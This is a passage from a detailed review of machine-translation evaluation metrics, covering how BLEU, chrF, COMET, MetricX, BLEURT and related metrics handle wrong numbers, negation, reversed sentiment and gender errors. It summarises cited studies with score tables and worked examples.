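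They compared these with a COMET model whose training data was 40% SMAUG examples with wrong numbers and names. They tested on DEMETR, ACES and WMT 2022 translations with MQM ratings, which covered three language pairs and four kinds of text. The first row of the table shows Kendall's τ with the human ratings, and the ACES rows use ACES's own version of τ.

| Test | COMET | With SMAUG errors | Weighted average | With BLEU and chrF inputs | With word tags |
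|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.321 | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.323 | 0.334 |
| DEMETR, critical errors | 95.8% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| DEMETR, all errors | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| ACES, addition | 0.349 | 0.520 | 0.367 | 0.443 | 0.427 |
| ACES, omission | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.828 | 0.724 | 0.666 |
| ACES, mistranslation | 0.186 | 0.255 | 0.216 | 0.148 | 0.189 |
| ACES, overtranslation | 0.270 | 0.308 | 0.176 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
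| ACES, undertranslation | 0.080 | 0.200 | −0.044 | −0.180 | 0.120 |
| ACES, untranslated | 0.709 | 0.580 | 0.894 | 0.618 | 0.686 |
| ACES-Score | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 10.3 |

COMET missed about a quarter fewer of DEMETR's critical errors when it took BLEU and chrF scores as inputs. But it became worse at detecting overtranslation and undertranslation in ACES, because the faulty translations there are near-copies of the reference, which string metrics score highly.

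The word tags are the best compromise of the three. They gave the only clear gain in agreement with human ratings and did no harm on most ACES categories. They made COMET slightly worse at detecting omissions, probably because the tags are attached to words in the translation, so a missing word can't be tagged.

SMAUG's errors helped most on ACES, including the mistranslation category, which contains the wrong numbers and names. They didn't help on DEMETR, but only about 1,000 of its 31,000 pairs involve numbers or names. Glushkova and colleagues also group the results by severity, so even a sizeable gain on numbers would barely show. The results support combining planted errors with word tags, which Glushkova and colleagues suggest but did not test.

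### Planted errors in MetricX-24

Google's developers also trained MetricX partly on planted errors. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, prepared seven kinds of artificial example, each with a fixed or calculated MQM score. An empty translation, gibberish, a fluent but unrelated sentence and a translation that appears twice in a row all get 25, the worst score. A missing final punctuation mark gets 1, and an exact copy of the reference gets 0. A translation with part of the text cut off gets between 5 and 25. They call this error undertranslation, although in ACES the word means a noun that is too general. They left the doubled translations out of training because the models learned to recognize those anyway.

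None of the seven is a wrong number or name. The training was very effective for the errors it does cover. In minimal pairs, the older MetricX-23 detected 57.8% of the cut-off translations, and MetricX-24 detected 98.8%. Newer rating data account for some of that improvement, so the fairest comparison is between versions of one model, MetricX-24-Hybrid, trained with and without the artificial examples. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 96.3% on cut-off translations and from 81.0% to 99.1% on unrelated sentences. Very few artificial examples were needed, as each kind made up about one in 5,000 examples in the final stage of training.

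Results for missing punctuation hardly improved, from 83.7% to 85.0%. Juraska and colleagues suspect that a 1-point penalty is too small to learn from when some of the references it applies to are imperfect. This fits the COMET experiment, where the smallest penalty for wrong numbers also had almost no effect. Developers who want a metric to catch wrong doses probably need to include them in its training data and penalize them heavily.

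### Do the newest metrics still miss numbers?

Wrong numbers are still common enough to matter, at least in smaller systems. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested open models on Chinese and English business text. They found error rates of up to 20% for large units such as "million" and "billion", even with Llama 3.1 8B. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) tested five models of up to about 7 billion parameters on English and German, and gave one point for the right value and one for the right format. The best model earned 92% of the points when translating numbers into German and 88% when translating them into English.

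A number's format can change its value. The English number 123,456 is written 123.456 in German, and a German reader would take an unconverted 123,456 as a little over 123. chrF counts this thousandfold error as one wrong character.

The evidence on recent learned metrics is less direct, since it mostly covers meaning-changing errors in general. *AskQE* (2025) reports average scores from reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX for translations from English into several languages, with planted errors. For Spanish, xCOMET gave 0.882 to translations with a harmless synonym, 0.885 to those with a misleading addition, 0.870 to those with an omission and 0.712 to those with altered content. MetricX, for which lower is better, gave 3.3, 2.5, 3.5 and 6.5 in the same order. Both metrics scored altered content much worse, but neither penalized a misleading addition more than a synonym. *Do Evaluation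 Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) also found errors that metrics missed, including substituted titles.

BLEURT-20 and BERTScore already beat chrF on DEMETR's number errors, so the best current metrics are probably at least as good as those two. That is an inference, so anyone who scores dosage instructions with a new metric should first try it on a few dozen wrong doses.

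### Classifiers that flag a critical error

With a metric, the user has to choose the score below which a translation counts as unsafe. In the dosage example, the translation with the tenfold overdose scored 96.1 on chrF and the correct paraphrase scored 71.6, so no cut-off would reject the first and accept the second. Critical-error classifiers instead label a translation ERR if it seriously changes the meaning of the source and NOT if it doesn't. They need only the source and the translation, so they can be used on new text that has no human translation.

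Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, built a test set for this task with 500 faulty and 500 acceptable German translations of English sentences from Stack Exchange and GOV.UK. GPT-4o planted the errors in translations by DeepL, three rounds of checks by a language model followed, and people verified the result. The faulty half contains 100 errors in numbers, units or dates, 100 in names, and 100 each in negation or sentiment, health and safety content, and toxic language. The test set also has ratings from 1 to 5 for severity and for distance from the source's meaning, which combine into a measure of harm that no string metric attempts:

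risk = 0.6 × severity + 0.4 × deviation in meaning

GPT-4o supplied these ratings, so they are a rough guide to harm at best.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026), by the same team, tested language models on this set and on an older one from WMT 2021, in which three annotators labelled translations of Wikipedia comments.

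| Model | SynCED-EnDe | WMT 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, trained for the task | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained for the task | 0.94 | 0.51 |

The results on SynCED-EnDe are the best evidence here that large language models can detect wrong numbers. Llama's scores imply about 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Even if all of them were missed number errors, Llama would have found at least three quarters of the 100 number errors, and the true share is probably much higher. But SynCED-EnDe may be easy for such models, because language models inserted the errors and helped to check them.

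Results are far worse on WMT 2021. Judging by its scores, GPT-4o flagged about 200 of the 300 faulty translations, but also about 220 of the 700 acceptable ones. Training GPT-4o-mini on some 170,000 labelled pairs roughly halved the false alarms but did not increase the number of errors caught. Chopra and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to subtler changes of meaning in the older set. Disagreement between annotators about what counts as critical probably contributes too. An MCC of 0.95 on planted errors is a poor guide to how a classifier will do on the errors that translation systems actually make.

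In *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters reached an MCC of 0.77 to 0.88 on SynCED-EnDe, but the smallest models tended to miss wrong numbers and names.

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested error detection on farm machinery manuals, where a service interval of 30 hours might become 300 or a tightening torque of 85 Nm might become 85 N. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on planted errors, compared English passages with their translations in 24 languages and reported differences. It detected most planted errors but was weak on units and on kinds of number change it hadn't seen in training. A simple rule that compares the numbers and units on both sides caught those errors but also flagged harmless rewrites. When Oksanen checked the model's alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false.

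## Negation and reversed sentiment: does the score fall as far as the meaning changes?

When Karpinska and colleagues inserted a negation into a good translation, BLEU's score fell in about 91% of cases. Yet Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, concluded that BLEU barely distinguishes errors that reverse a sentence's sentiment from errors that don't. Both results can be right, because the 91% includes every fall in the score, however small, while Saadany and Orăsan looked at how far the score fell. BLEU usually falls when a translation gains or loses a "not", but only about as much as it would for any other word.

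One of their examples is an Arabic tweet that means "People are dead, starving in your presence, may God not forgive you". Twitter's built-in translation left out "not" and so turned a curse into a prayer for forgiveness. They compare it with a version that keeps the curse but has "hungry" for "starving", which is a little weak but faithful. With SacreBLEU's default settings, the two versions score as follows:

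| Translation | BLEU | chrF | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" left out | 81.5 | 90.6 | 8.3% |
| "hungry" for "starving" | 78.3 | 82.1 | 8.3% |

BLEU and chrF score the reversed version higher than the faithful one, and TER scores them equally. The dosage instruction without its "not" also outscored a correct paraphrase, but that paraphrase had two synonyms, and here one synonym is enough to make the faithful version score lower on BLEU. METEOR does little better. Saadany and Orăsan report a METEOR score of 0.91 without the "not" and 0.99 with it, and they attribute the small gap to METEOR's lower weight for function words.

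### Restaurant reviews with the verdict reversed

To measure this beyond single examples, Saadany and Orăsan took 100 English restaurant reviews and edited each in four ways, using the original as the reference. No translation system was involved. The table shows their edits to "But the staff was so horrible to us", with BLEU scores calculated for this sentence alone.

| Edit | Result | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
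| One non-critical error | But the staff was so horrible to him | 84.1 |
| One critical error | But the staff was so nice to us | 59.5 |
| Both errors | But the staff was so nice to him | 54.1 |
| Nonsense | But the team was so to him | 17.0 |

Calling the staff "nice" instead of "horrible" lowers the BLEU score by 25 points more than changing "us" to "him", but only because "horrible" is further inside the sentence and "us" is the last word. Over all 100 reviews, such effects of word position nearly cancelled out. The average scores for critical and non-critical errors differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore.

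BERTScore still averaged 0.85 on translations with a critical error. Saadany and Orăsan attribute this to opposites such as "great" and "terrible" having similar embeddings. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected the same problem with numbers.

All three metrics scored the nonsense versions much lower, but those versions changed three words instead of one, and BLEU would also fall a long way for three harmless synonyms. The lower scores therefore don't show that the metrics detect nonsense. The non-critical errors are not quite harmless, since "horrible to him" changes who was treated badly. A synonym would have been a cleaner comparison, but a metric sensitive to meaning should still separate the two kinds of error by more than 3 points.

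They also collected 1,700 real tweets and their translations by Twitter's service. Native speakers judged that 1,004 translations kept the original sentiment and that 696 lost it through one or two errors, such as a missing negation, a misread idiom or a word with two senses. For the English tweets, METEOR gave faithful and distorted translations similar average scores, while BERTScore fell steadily as the number of errors rose. For the Arabic and Spanish tweets, the average gap between faithful and distorted translations was 7 points on METEOR and 8 on BERTScore.

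Some of the individual scores behind these averages are badly misleading. One translation turned "What is this amount of happiness" into "What is this amount of anger" and scored 0.65 on BLEU and 0.89 on BERTScore. Another tweet was translated faithfully, as "My love is like clouds" where the reference had "Sweetie like clouds", and also scored 0.65 on BLEU but only 0.52 on BERTScore. The tweets differ, so this isn't a minimal pair, but a user who set a minimum score on either metric couldn't accept the faithful translation and reject the wrong one.

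### Adding a weight for sentiment

If equal weights are the trouble, unequal ones might help. With two more colleagues, the same researchers tried this in another study. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*, reduce a metric's score according to the sentiment of the words that don't match:

adjusted score = metric score × (1 − p), where p = |S_ref − S_out| / 2

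S_ref is the average sentiment value of the unmatched words in the reference, with more weight given to words with stronger sentiment. S_out is the same average for the output. The values come from a dictionary of 155,000 words. Twitter's translation of a tweet saying that God would not forgive a bomber left out the "not". The dictionary value of "not" is −1 and the unmatched word in the output is neutral, so p is 0.5 and the METEOR score falls from 0.92 to 0.46.

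They tested the adjustment on 400 tweets, of which 300 had translation errors only in the words that carry the sentiment. The reference translators corrected those words and kept as much of the rest as they could, and people rated from 1 to 10 how well each translation conveyed the sentiment. This tests fairly directly whether the score falls in proportion to the change in meaning, because it mostly removes other differences in wording that might hide the effect of the error. The adjustment raised BLEU's correlation with the ratings from only 0.16 to 0.33, and BERTScore's from 0.39 to 0.59.

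The adjustment would cut the BLEU score for the dosage instruction with the missing "not" from 80.5 to about 40, well below the correct paraphrase's 63.9, if the dictionary treats "must" and "per" as roughly neutral. But numbers presumably carry no sentiment, so the tenfold overdose would still score 80.0. Saadany and colleagues also found distortions that the adjustment missed even in tweets. For example, "I was saddened by him" and "I made him sad" contain equally sad words but describe different people as sad.

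### How far do people think the score should fall?

Nobody can call a fall too small without some idea of the right size. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, asked people. They wrote templates for changing a text, such as adding a negation ("It will rain on Monday" becomes "It will not rain on Monday"), and showed them to 15 computer science graduates with a background in language processing. The annotators gave each template a penalty from 0 (no change in meaning) to 10 (a drastic change). The researchers then applied the templates to English reference translations of Chinese news and compared the two falls, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

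deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before)

A deviation of zero means the metric fell as far as people thought it should, and a negative deviation means it fell too little. In the dosage instruction, the missing "not" lowers BLEU by 0.195 from a perfect score. If people would lower the score by 0.8, the deviation is 0.195 − 0.8, or about −0.6. Leaving out "the" also lowers BLEU by 0.195, so the drop can match people's judgments for both words only if people consider them equally important.

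Sai and colleagues found that negations, antonyms, wrong names and wrong numbers lowered scores from BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore (another metric based on embeddings) far less than they lowered human ratings. These metrics were among those that agreed best with human ratings overall.

The exact deviations may be misleading, partly because the annotators rated each template once, not each sentence. A negation therefore had the same target penalty in a weather forecast as in a safety warning. Karpinska and colleagues add that many of the templates change more than one aspect of a sentence and that nobody checked the results by hand. The deviations also depend on the range of scores a metric uses. If a metric scores nearly all translations between 0.8 and 1, a fall of 0.1 is large for that metric but small compared with a human penalty of 0.8. DEMETR's sensitivity ratio avoids this problem,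 but it doesn't include human judgments of how far the score should fall.

People don't always weigh errors correctly either. Popov and colleagues measured how often evaluators marked a major error and, separately, how often they also rated it as severe enough. Both human evaluators and language models often found a major error but rated it as minor. One language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, instead marked too many major errors, about six times as many as the experts did.

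### chrF follows judgments of meaning better than BLEU

A broader test is whether a metric's score follows how similar in meaning people judge two sentences to be, whatever the error. This matters for research on attacks, which are small changes to a source sentence meant to make a translation system fail. An attack proves little if it changes the meaning of the source, so in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Michel, Li and colleagues wanted to find out which metric could detect such a change.

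The study used 900 pairs of French source sentences, each pair showing a sentence before and after an attack replaced one, two or three of its words. It also used 1,200 English pairs, each made up of a reference translation and a machine translation; in 900 of these, the machine translation came from an attacked sentence. Two people rated each pair from 0 (completely different meaning, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, and both well formed), and a third settled disagreements. The table shows how well each metric correlated with the ratings.

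| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, before and after the attack | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English, reference and translation | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF came first in both languages, although its lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. One kind of attack swaps letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi", and this might seem to explain the French result, since chrF gives credit for the letters that still match. It isn't the whole explanation. For another kind of attack, which replaces a word with one that has a similar embedding, chrF still led with 0.606, against 0.584 for METEOR and 0.534 for BLEU. It also led when the researchers looked only at pairs with a single changed word.

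Even so, a correlation of 0.497 means that chrF accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the English ratings. The errors also differ from a fluent reversal. One attack changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") to "construisant faire cela ?" (roughly "building do this?"), which is obviously wrong. The study is good evidence that chrF is a better general guide to meaning than BLEU, but it provides little evidence about a lost "not". Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78, and the curse without its "not" is also above that level, at 90.6.

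### Ranking systems on sentences with negation

Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, studied negation in ordinary system output instead of planted errors. They used the systems submitted to WMT in 2018 and split the test sentences by whether the English text contained a negation. A program found the negations by looking for words such as "not" and "never" and forms such as "impossible". For each group, they ranked the systems by human ratings and by each metric, then compared each metric's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ. The table gives τ for sentences with negation, then for those without.

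| Direction | BLEU | chrF++ | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| German–English | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Estonian–English | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| Turkish–English | −0.32 / −0.60 | −0.74 / −0.20 | −0.53 / 0.00 |
| Finnish–English | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.94 |
| Czech–English | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
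| Chinese–English | 0.47 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.82 |
| English–Russian | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.94 |
| English–German | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| English–Estonian | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| English–Turkish | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.79 |
| English–Finnish | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.94 | 0.79 / 0.91 |
| English–Czech | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
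| English–Chinese | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.65 | −0.16 / 0.32 |

Most of the correlations are lower for sentences with negation. Hossain and colleagues write that the metrics did worse on these sentences, or at most slightly better, in every direction except those involving Finnish or Turkish. None of the Turkish–English correlations is statistically significant, and for English–Turkish, BLEU does much better with negation while the other two metrics do worse. The Finnish exception is hard to see in the 2018 figures, where chrF++ and METEOR both drop sharply, but it is clearer in 2019, when METEOR's τ for Finnish–English was 0.76 without negation and 0.88 with it. They don't list another exception, METEOR's rise for Czech–English in 2018.

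They also conclude that BLEU is less suited than chrF++ or METEOR to sentences with negation, but their results support this only for translation into English. In 2018, leaving out Turkish, BLEU's average τ with negation was 0.68, down from 0.81, the largest drop of the three. chrF++ averaged 0.74 and METEOR 0.75. In 2019 BLEU was last again, but only just (0.637 against METEOR's 0.640). For translation out of English, BLEU's average was slightly higher with negation than without, and METEOR was the weakest.

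The study compares correlations rather than minimal pairs, so it can't show how much BLEU falls when a system drops a "not". Most translations in the negation group get the negation right. When Hossain and colleagues checked translations into English by hand, they found negation errors in 17.2% of the sentences with negation from Turkish, 11.0% from Lithuanian, 8.3% from Russian, 7.5% from German and 2.7% from Finnish. Some of these errors completely reversed the meaning. For example, a Turkish sentence told people not to run for office if they can't take heat from voters, but the best system's version said that anyone who can't take criticism is "a candidate for state duty". Such errors are few, so other differences between the translations largely determine the rankings.

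The lower correlations may also be partly noise. Only 9.6% to 20% of the sentences contain a negation, so the human rankings for that group rest on far fewer ratings. On the Chinese–English sentences with negation, one system moved from ninth place to first in the human ranking. There are also few systems, so the drop in BLEU's τ from 0.80 to 0.60 for Czech–English amounts to one more pair of systems in the wrong order. Hossain and colleagues don't report a comparison with random samples of the same size from the other sentences, which would be fairer. Their results are consistent with metrics handling negation badly, but the edited reviews and tweets are much stronger evidence.

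### Training a metric to penalize negation

Learned metrics can be trained to give negation more weight. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) fine-tuned a very small version of BLEURT on sentence pairs, with a target score of 0 if one sentence negated the other and 1 if it paraphrased it. They included ordinary WMT ratings in the training data so that the metric would still detect other errors. They then measured its sensitivity on DEMETR, where a value of 1 means that an error lowers the score as much as an empty translation does.

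| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |

The new metric, NegBLEURT, gives a negated translation almost no credit, which is about right for a safety warning. It also became more sensitive to antonyms, probably because its training pairs included some. However, it hardly improved on wrong numbers, and it penalizes shuffling all the words in a sentence far less than negating it. That weakness may be partly due to the model it started from, which is much smaller than BLEURT-20. As with COMET and MetricX, the added examples helped mainly with the errors they covered.

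### When a metric misses the error altogether

Changing the weights doesn't help if the metric doesn't detect the error. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three metrics on 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts, which are full of slang and puns. In one post, the writer asks what something cost, using a word that normally means "metre" as slang for money. The literal translation, "how many meters of this did you buy?", scored 0.880 on XCOMET. The table compares average scores for translations with no errors and those with severe errors.

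| Score | No error | Severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.326 | 0.287 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.532 | 0.569 |
| XCOMET | 0.568 | 0.743 |
| BERTScore | 0.573 | 0.622 |

All three metrics gave higher scores to the translations with severe errors. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to literal translations, which stay close to the source's wording and so score well on a metric that doesn't account for the slang. The translations with severe errors may also come from different posts than the good ones, so the errors may not be the only reason for the higher scores. Qiu and colleagues didn't test BLEU, chrF or TER, which would at least compare each translation's wording with a reference.

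Large language models agreed with the human ratings more than the three metrics did, but still not well. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.438 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.338 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.071 for the metrics. Missing knowledge explains a good part of the failure. With short notes explaining the slang, a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave exactly the human rating to 44.4% of translations, up from 31.6% without them.

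## Gender errors: scoring against a reference with the gender swapped

BLEU detected 84% of the wrong genders that Karpinska and colleagues inserted into English translations, where the mistake often changes a single pronoun. In Italian, French or Spanish, the same mistake can also change participles, adjectives, nouns and articles, so a string metric's penalty for it depends heavily on the target language.

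Translation systems still make these errors. English often doesn't specify a gender that Italian has to mark, and systems tend to pick the masculine. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) found that translation models with the architecture of today's large language models don't generally handle gender better than older designs, although instruction tuning makes them default to the masculine less often.

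### One pronoun in English, three endings in Italian

Suppose the reference is about a woman:

- She was born and brought up in Mumbai, but then moved to Rome with the whole family.
- È nata e cresciuta a Mumbai, ma poi si è trasferita a Roma con tutta la famiglia.

Both versions have 19 tokens. Changing the person from a woman to a man changes only one word in the English, "She" to "He", but three in the Italian, which become "nato", "cresciuto" and "trasferito".

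| Language | Words changed | BLEU matches lost | BLEU | chrF | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 4 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 5.3% |
| Italian | 3 | 24 | 63.7 | 83.2 | 15.8% |

The same false statement lowers BLEU by 6 points in English and 36 in Italian, partly because "She" is the first word of its sentence and so appears in fewer of the n-grams BLEU counts. chrF falls less than BLEU in Italian because "nata" and "nato" share three of their four letters. Three harmless synonyms in the same places would lower BLEU just as much.

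Related languages also differ in how many words show gender. If a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", two Italian words are feminine ("nata" and "cresciuta") but only one French word is ("née"), because "j'ai grandi" is the same for everyone. Sometimes English shows gender where the other language doesn't. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) gives a sentence about "her short stories" whose Spanish translation would be identical for a man.

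### Scoring one output against two references

An ordinary BLEU score can't show how well a system handles gender, because the rest of the translation affects the score too. In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) therefore score each output twice, once against the correct reference and once against a copy in which every gender-marked word has the opposite gender. They then subtract the second score from the first. The output and the rest of the reference stay the same, so any difference comes from the n-grams that contain gender-marked words.

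The MuST-SHE test set contains 1,062 segments of TED talks with Italian translations and 1,074 with French ones. In about half of the segments, speakers talk about themselves and only the voice reveals their gender. In the others, the text reveals the gender through words such as "she" or "mom".

The test covered three speech translation systems. The end-to-end system translates directly from the audio. The cascade first transcribes the speech and then translates the text, so the translation step has no access to the voice. The tagged cascade also receives a label with the speaker's gender. The last two columns show the gap separately for segments that require feminine forms and segments that require masculine forms.

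| System | BLEU, correct reference | BLEU, swapped reference | Gap | Gap, feminine | Gap, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, end-to-end | 21.5 | 19.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Italian, cascade | 24.1 | 22.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Italian, tagged cascade | 23.8 | 20.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| French, end-to-end | 27.9 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| French, cascade | 32.2 | 30.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
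| French, tagged cascade | 32.2 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

A positive gap means that a system produces the right gender more often than the wrong one, and a smaller gap on feminine segments indicates a bias towards masculine forms. The gaps are small because only about 2,000 of the 30,000 words are gender-marked, and because wrong forms offset right ones.

The tag did not significantly change ordinary BLEU, which stayed at 32.2 in French, but it widened the French gap from 2.1 to 3.6. A developer who looked only at ordinary BLEU would have concluded that the tag did not help.

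Bentivogli and colleagues caution that the gap can hide differences because BLEU pools all the words in the test set. They also computed TER, and the results were fully consistent with BLEU's.

### Counting the gender-marked words

They therefore also counted how many of the gender-marked words in each reference appeared in the output. The table gives the percentages that appeared in the right gender and in the wrong gender.

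| System | All words, right / wrong | Feminine words, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, end-to-end | 43.3 / 16.4 | 34.2 / 24.0 |
| Italian, cascade | 41.1 / 17.5 | 33.7 / 24.5 |
| Italian, tagged cascade | 48.0 / 10.4 | 44.7 / 14.0 |
| French, end-to-end | 46.0 / 19.0 | 35.8 / 25.0 |
| French, cascade | 49.6 / 20.5 | 39.6 / 26.2 |
| French, tagged cascade | 57.2 / 11.3 | 53.8 / 11.8 |

In French, the tag cut the share of words in the wrong gender almost in half.

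The BLEU gap follows these word counts quite well but is much coarser. One point of gap corresponds to a difference of roughly 13 to 15 percentage points between right and wrong words. The end-to-end system and the plain cascade have the same BLEU gap in both languages, although the word counts put the end-to-end system slightly ahead in Italian and slightly behind in French. Judging by the BLEU gap, the tagged French system no longer seems to favour the masculine (3.6 against 3.5), but the word counts show that it still does somewhat.

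The worst failure, which can't be seen in the totals, occurred when women talked about themselves. The plain cascade then put 15.9% of the marked Italian words in the right gender and 34.5% in the wrong one. Its BLEU gap on feminine segments was still positive because it did much better where the gender was clear from the text.

About 40% of the marked Italian words appeared in neither gender, because the system used a different word or none. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) therefore splits the measure into term coverage, the share of marked words that appear in either gender, and gender accuracy, the share of those in the correct gender. Judging from the published percentages, the tag left the Italian cascade's coverage at just under 60% but raised its gender accuracy from about 70% to 82%. The official MuST-SHE script reports both measures, according to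 *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023), which used BLEU only for overall quality.

### MT-GenEval: gender accuracy apart from quality

MT-GenEval covers translation from English into eight languages, using sentences from Wikipedia. It also has a correct reference and one with the opposite gender, but it replaces BLEU with a simple rule. An output is wrong if it contains any word that occurs only in the opposite-gender reference:

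(words in opposite reference − words in correct reference) ∩ words in output ≠ ∅

In the Mumbai example, the forbidden words are "nato", "cresciuto" and "trasferito". The sentence fails if it contains any of them, so the number of gendered endings no longer affects the size of the penalty.

One part of the test set contains each sentence in a feminine and a masculine version. A system gets credit only if it translates both correctly, so one that always chooses the masculine gets none. On the other part, where an earlier sentence reveals the gender, the rule agreed fairly well with professional translators, with F1 scores from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish.

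The rule only looks for forbidden words, so an output with a wrongly gendered synonym passes if neither reference contains that synonym. So does an empty output. Currey and colleagues acknowledge the problem with synonyms. Their rule doesn't measure quality in general, and they suspected that quality might differ between sentences about women and men, so they report a second figure:

quality gap = BLEU on masculine sentences − BLEU on feminine sentences

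The gap averaged 9.6 points for three commercial systems. It was below half a point for Arabic and between 12.9 and 15.3 for Russian. A German speaker checked the sentences with the most extreme differences and found that most also differed in parts unrelated to gender. For example, one system translated "I wanted my mother back" as "I took care of my mother", but did better when the sentence said "father".

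This is good evidence that such differences exist, but it doesn't show how much of the 9.6 points they explain. Masculine endings in a sentence about a woman also lower BLEU, by 36 points in the Mumbai example. The quality gap therefore reflects both poorer translation and gender errors, although the aim was to keep the two apart.

### Learned metrics that prefer one gender

Learned metrics can pick up stereotypes from the text and ratings they are trained on. *BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) tested for this with 396 pairs of English sentences. For the reference "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", one output replaces the second "the nurse" with "she" and the other replaces it with "he". The reference doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so both outputs should get the same score.

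They rescaled each metric's scores to 0–100. The average difference within a pair was 0.10 for BLEU, 1.23 for chrF, 6.99 for BERTScore and 27.08 for BLEURT. In the nurse example, "she" scored 72.5 on BERTScore and "he" scored 53.4. If differences for and against the stereotype are allowed to cancel out, the average difference falls to 0.15 for chrF, 4.43 for BERTScore and 7.92 for BLEURT.

BLEU looks fair here only because neither pronoun is in the reference. It likewise gave equal scores to the two versions of the baker example in ACES, even though one was wrong, so equal scores can mean that a metric doesn't detect gender at all.

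In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) separated the two possibilities. They used 11 reference-free metrics to score pairs of human translations that differ only in the gendered words. When the English left the gender open, most metrics scored the masculine version higher. When the English revealed the gender, the researchers counted how often a metric failed to score the correct version strictly higher. The last column is the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men.

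| Metric | Errors | Women / men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| MetricX-23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1.13 |

Mistral 7B, used as an LLM judge, scored feminine and masculine versions almost equally when the gender was open, as a fair judge would, but it also failed in 74% of cases where only one version was right. When the clue to the gender was in the preceding sentence, it gave both versions the same score 85% of the time. xCOMET XL usually detects gender, but it makes nearly twice as many errors about women as about men.

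Even a small preference for one gender matters when developers use a metric to filter training data. Zaranis and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL would have kept 75% of the masculine Italian translations and 63% of the equally valid feminine ones.

Newer metrics have the same problem. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of COMETKiwi and MetricX-24, and GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4.1-mini. When the gender was ambiguous, every metric favoured the masculine translation in all six languages. When it was explicit, COMETKiwi 22 scored the correct translation higher in 99.2% of German pairs but only 55.3% of Hindi pairs.

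Their correction has a language model write versions of the translation with other genders, which the original metric then scores. From these scores they compute a bias value B, which grows when valid versions get different scores or a wrong one outscores a right one. The final score is a weighted average:

final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × metric's score, where w = B / (1 + B)

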